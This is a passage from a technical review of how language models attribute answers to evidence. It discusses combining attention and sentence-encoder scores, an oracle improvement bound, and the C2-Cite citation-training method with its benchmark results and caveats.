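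They also calculated a version of the error-overlap ceiling, which they call the Oracle Improvement Bound. For each pair of methods, it is the share of all the evidence that the weaker method correctly found and the stronger one missed. In the independent-error example above, this would be 15.6%. The bound was low on RepliQA, where nearly every method was already almost perfect, so no way of combining the scores could have helped much.

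The study didn't test a combination of only attention and the sentence encoder. It also left out embedding gradients and hidden-state similarity, the latter because Hirsch and colleagues had found that it performed only moderately well in a more detailed task. No study discussed here combines finished attention scores with either of these on question answering. Testing attention with hidden-state similarity would take little compute, because one forward pass can supply both scores.

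### Training a model to cite

*C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) changes both embeddings and attention in a model trained to write citations. Citation markers such as "[2]" normally have the same embedding whatever document they refer to. C2-Cite replaces this embedding with the average of the document's token embeddings. When the model is about to cite, it compares a transformed version of its current hidden state with these document averages and chooses the closest match. A separate training penalty encourages the words after a citation to attend to its marker, and to attend less the further they are from it.

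The researchers trained Llama-3-8B in this way and tested it on ASQA, ELI5 and QAMPARI, a set of questions with several correct answers. The model's average citation F1 score was 53.2, compared with 50.3 for Front, the strongest earlier system they tested. Both changes helped, but which one mattered more depended on the dataset. On ASQA, the F1 score fell from 75.3 to 48.8 without the document embeddings and to 70.4 without the attention penalty. On QAMPARI, it fell from 29.6 to 26.1 without the embeddings and to 18.6 without the penalty.

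These results show that embeddings and attention can both help a model learn to cite. They don't show that combining the two gives a better explanation of an existing answer, since C2-Cite changes the model that writes the answer. In the tests, another model judged whether the cited documents supported the text, but no cited documents were removed to see whether the answer depended on them.

The training also makes C2-Cite's attention less useful as independent evidence. Yu and colleagues set a target of 0.3 for the total attention to earlier citation markers and divided it among them according to distance. A high weight on a marker may therefore reflect that target rather than the document's importance. As with models trained to make attention match gradients, agreement between the attention weights and the citations would partly result from the training.
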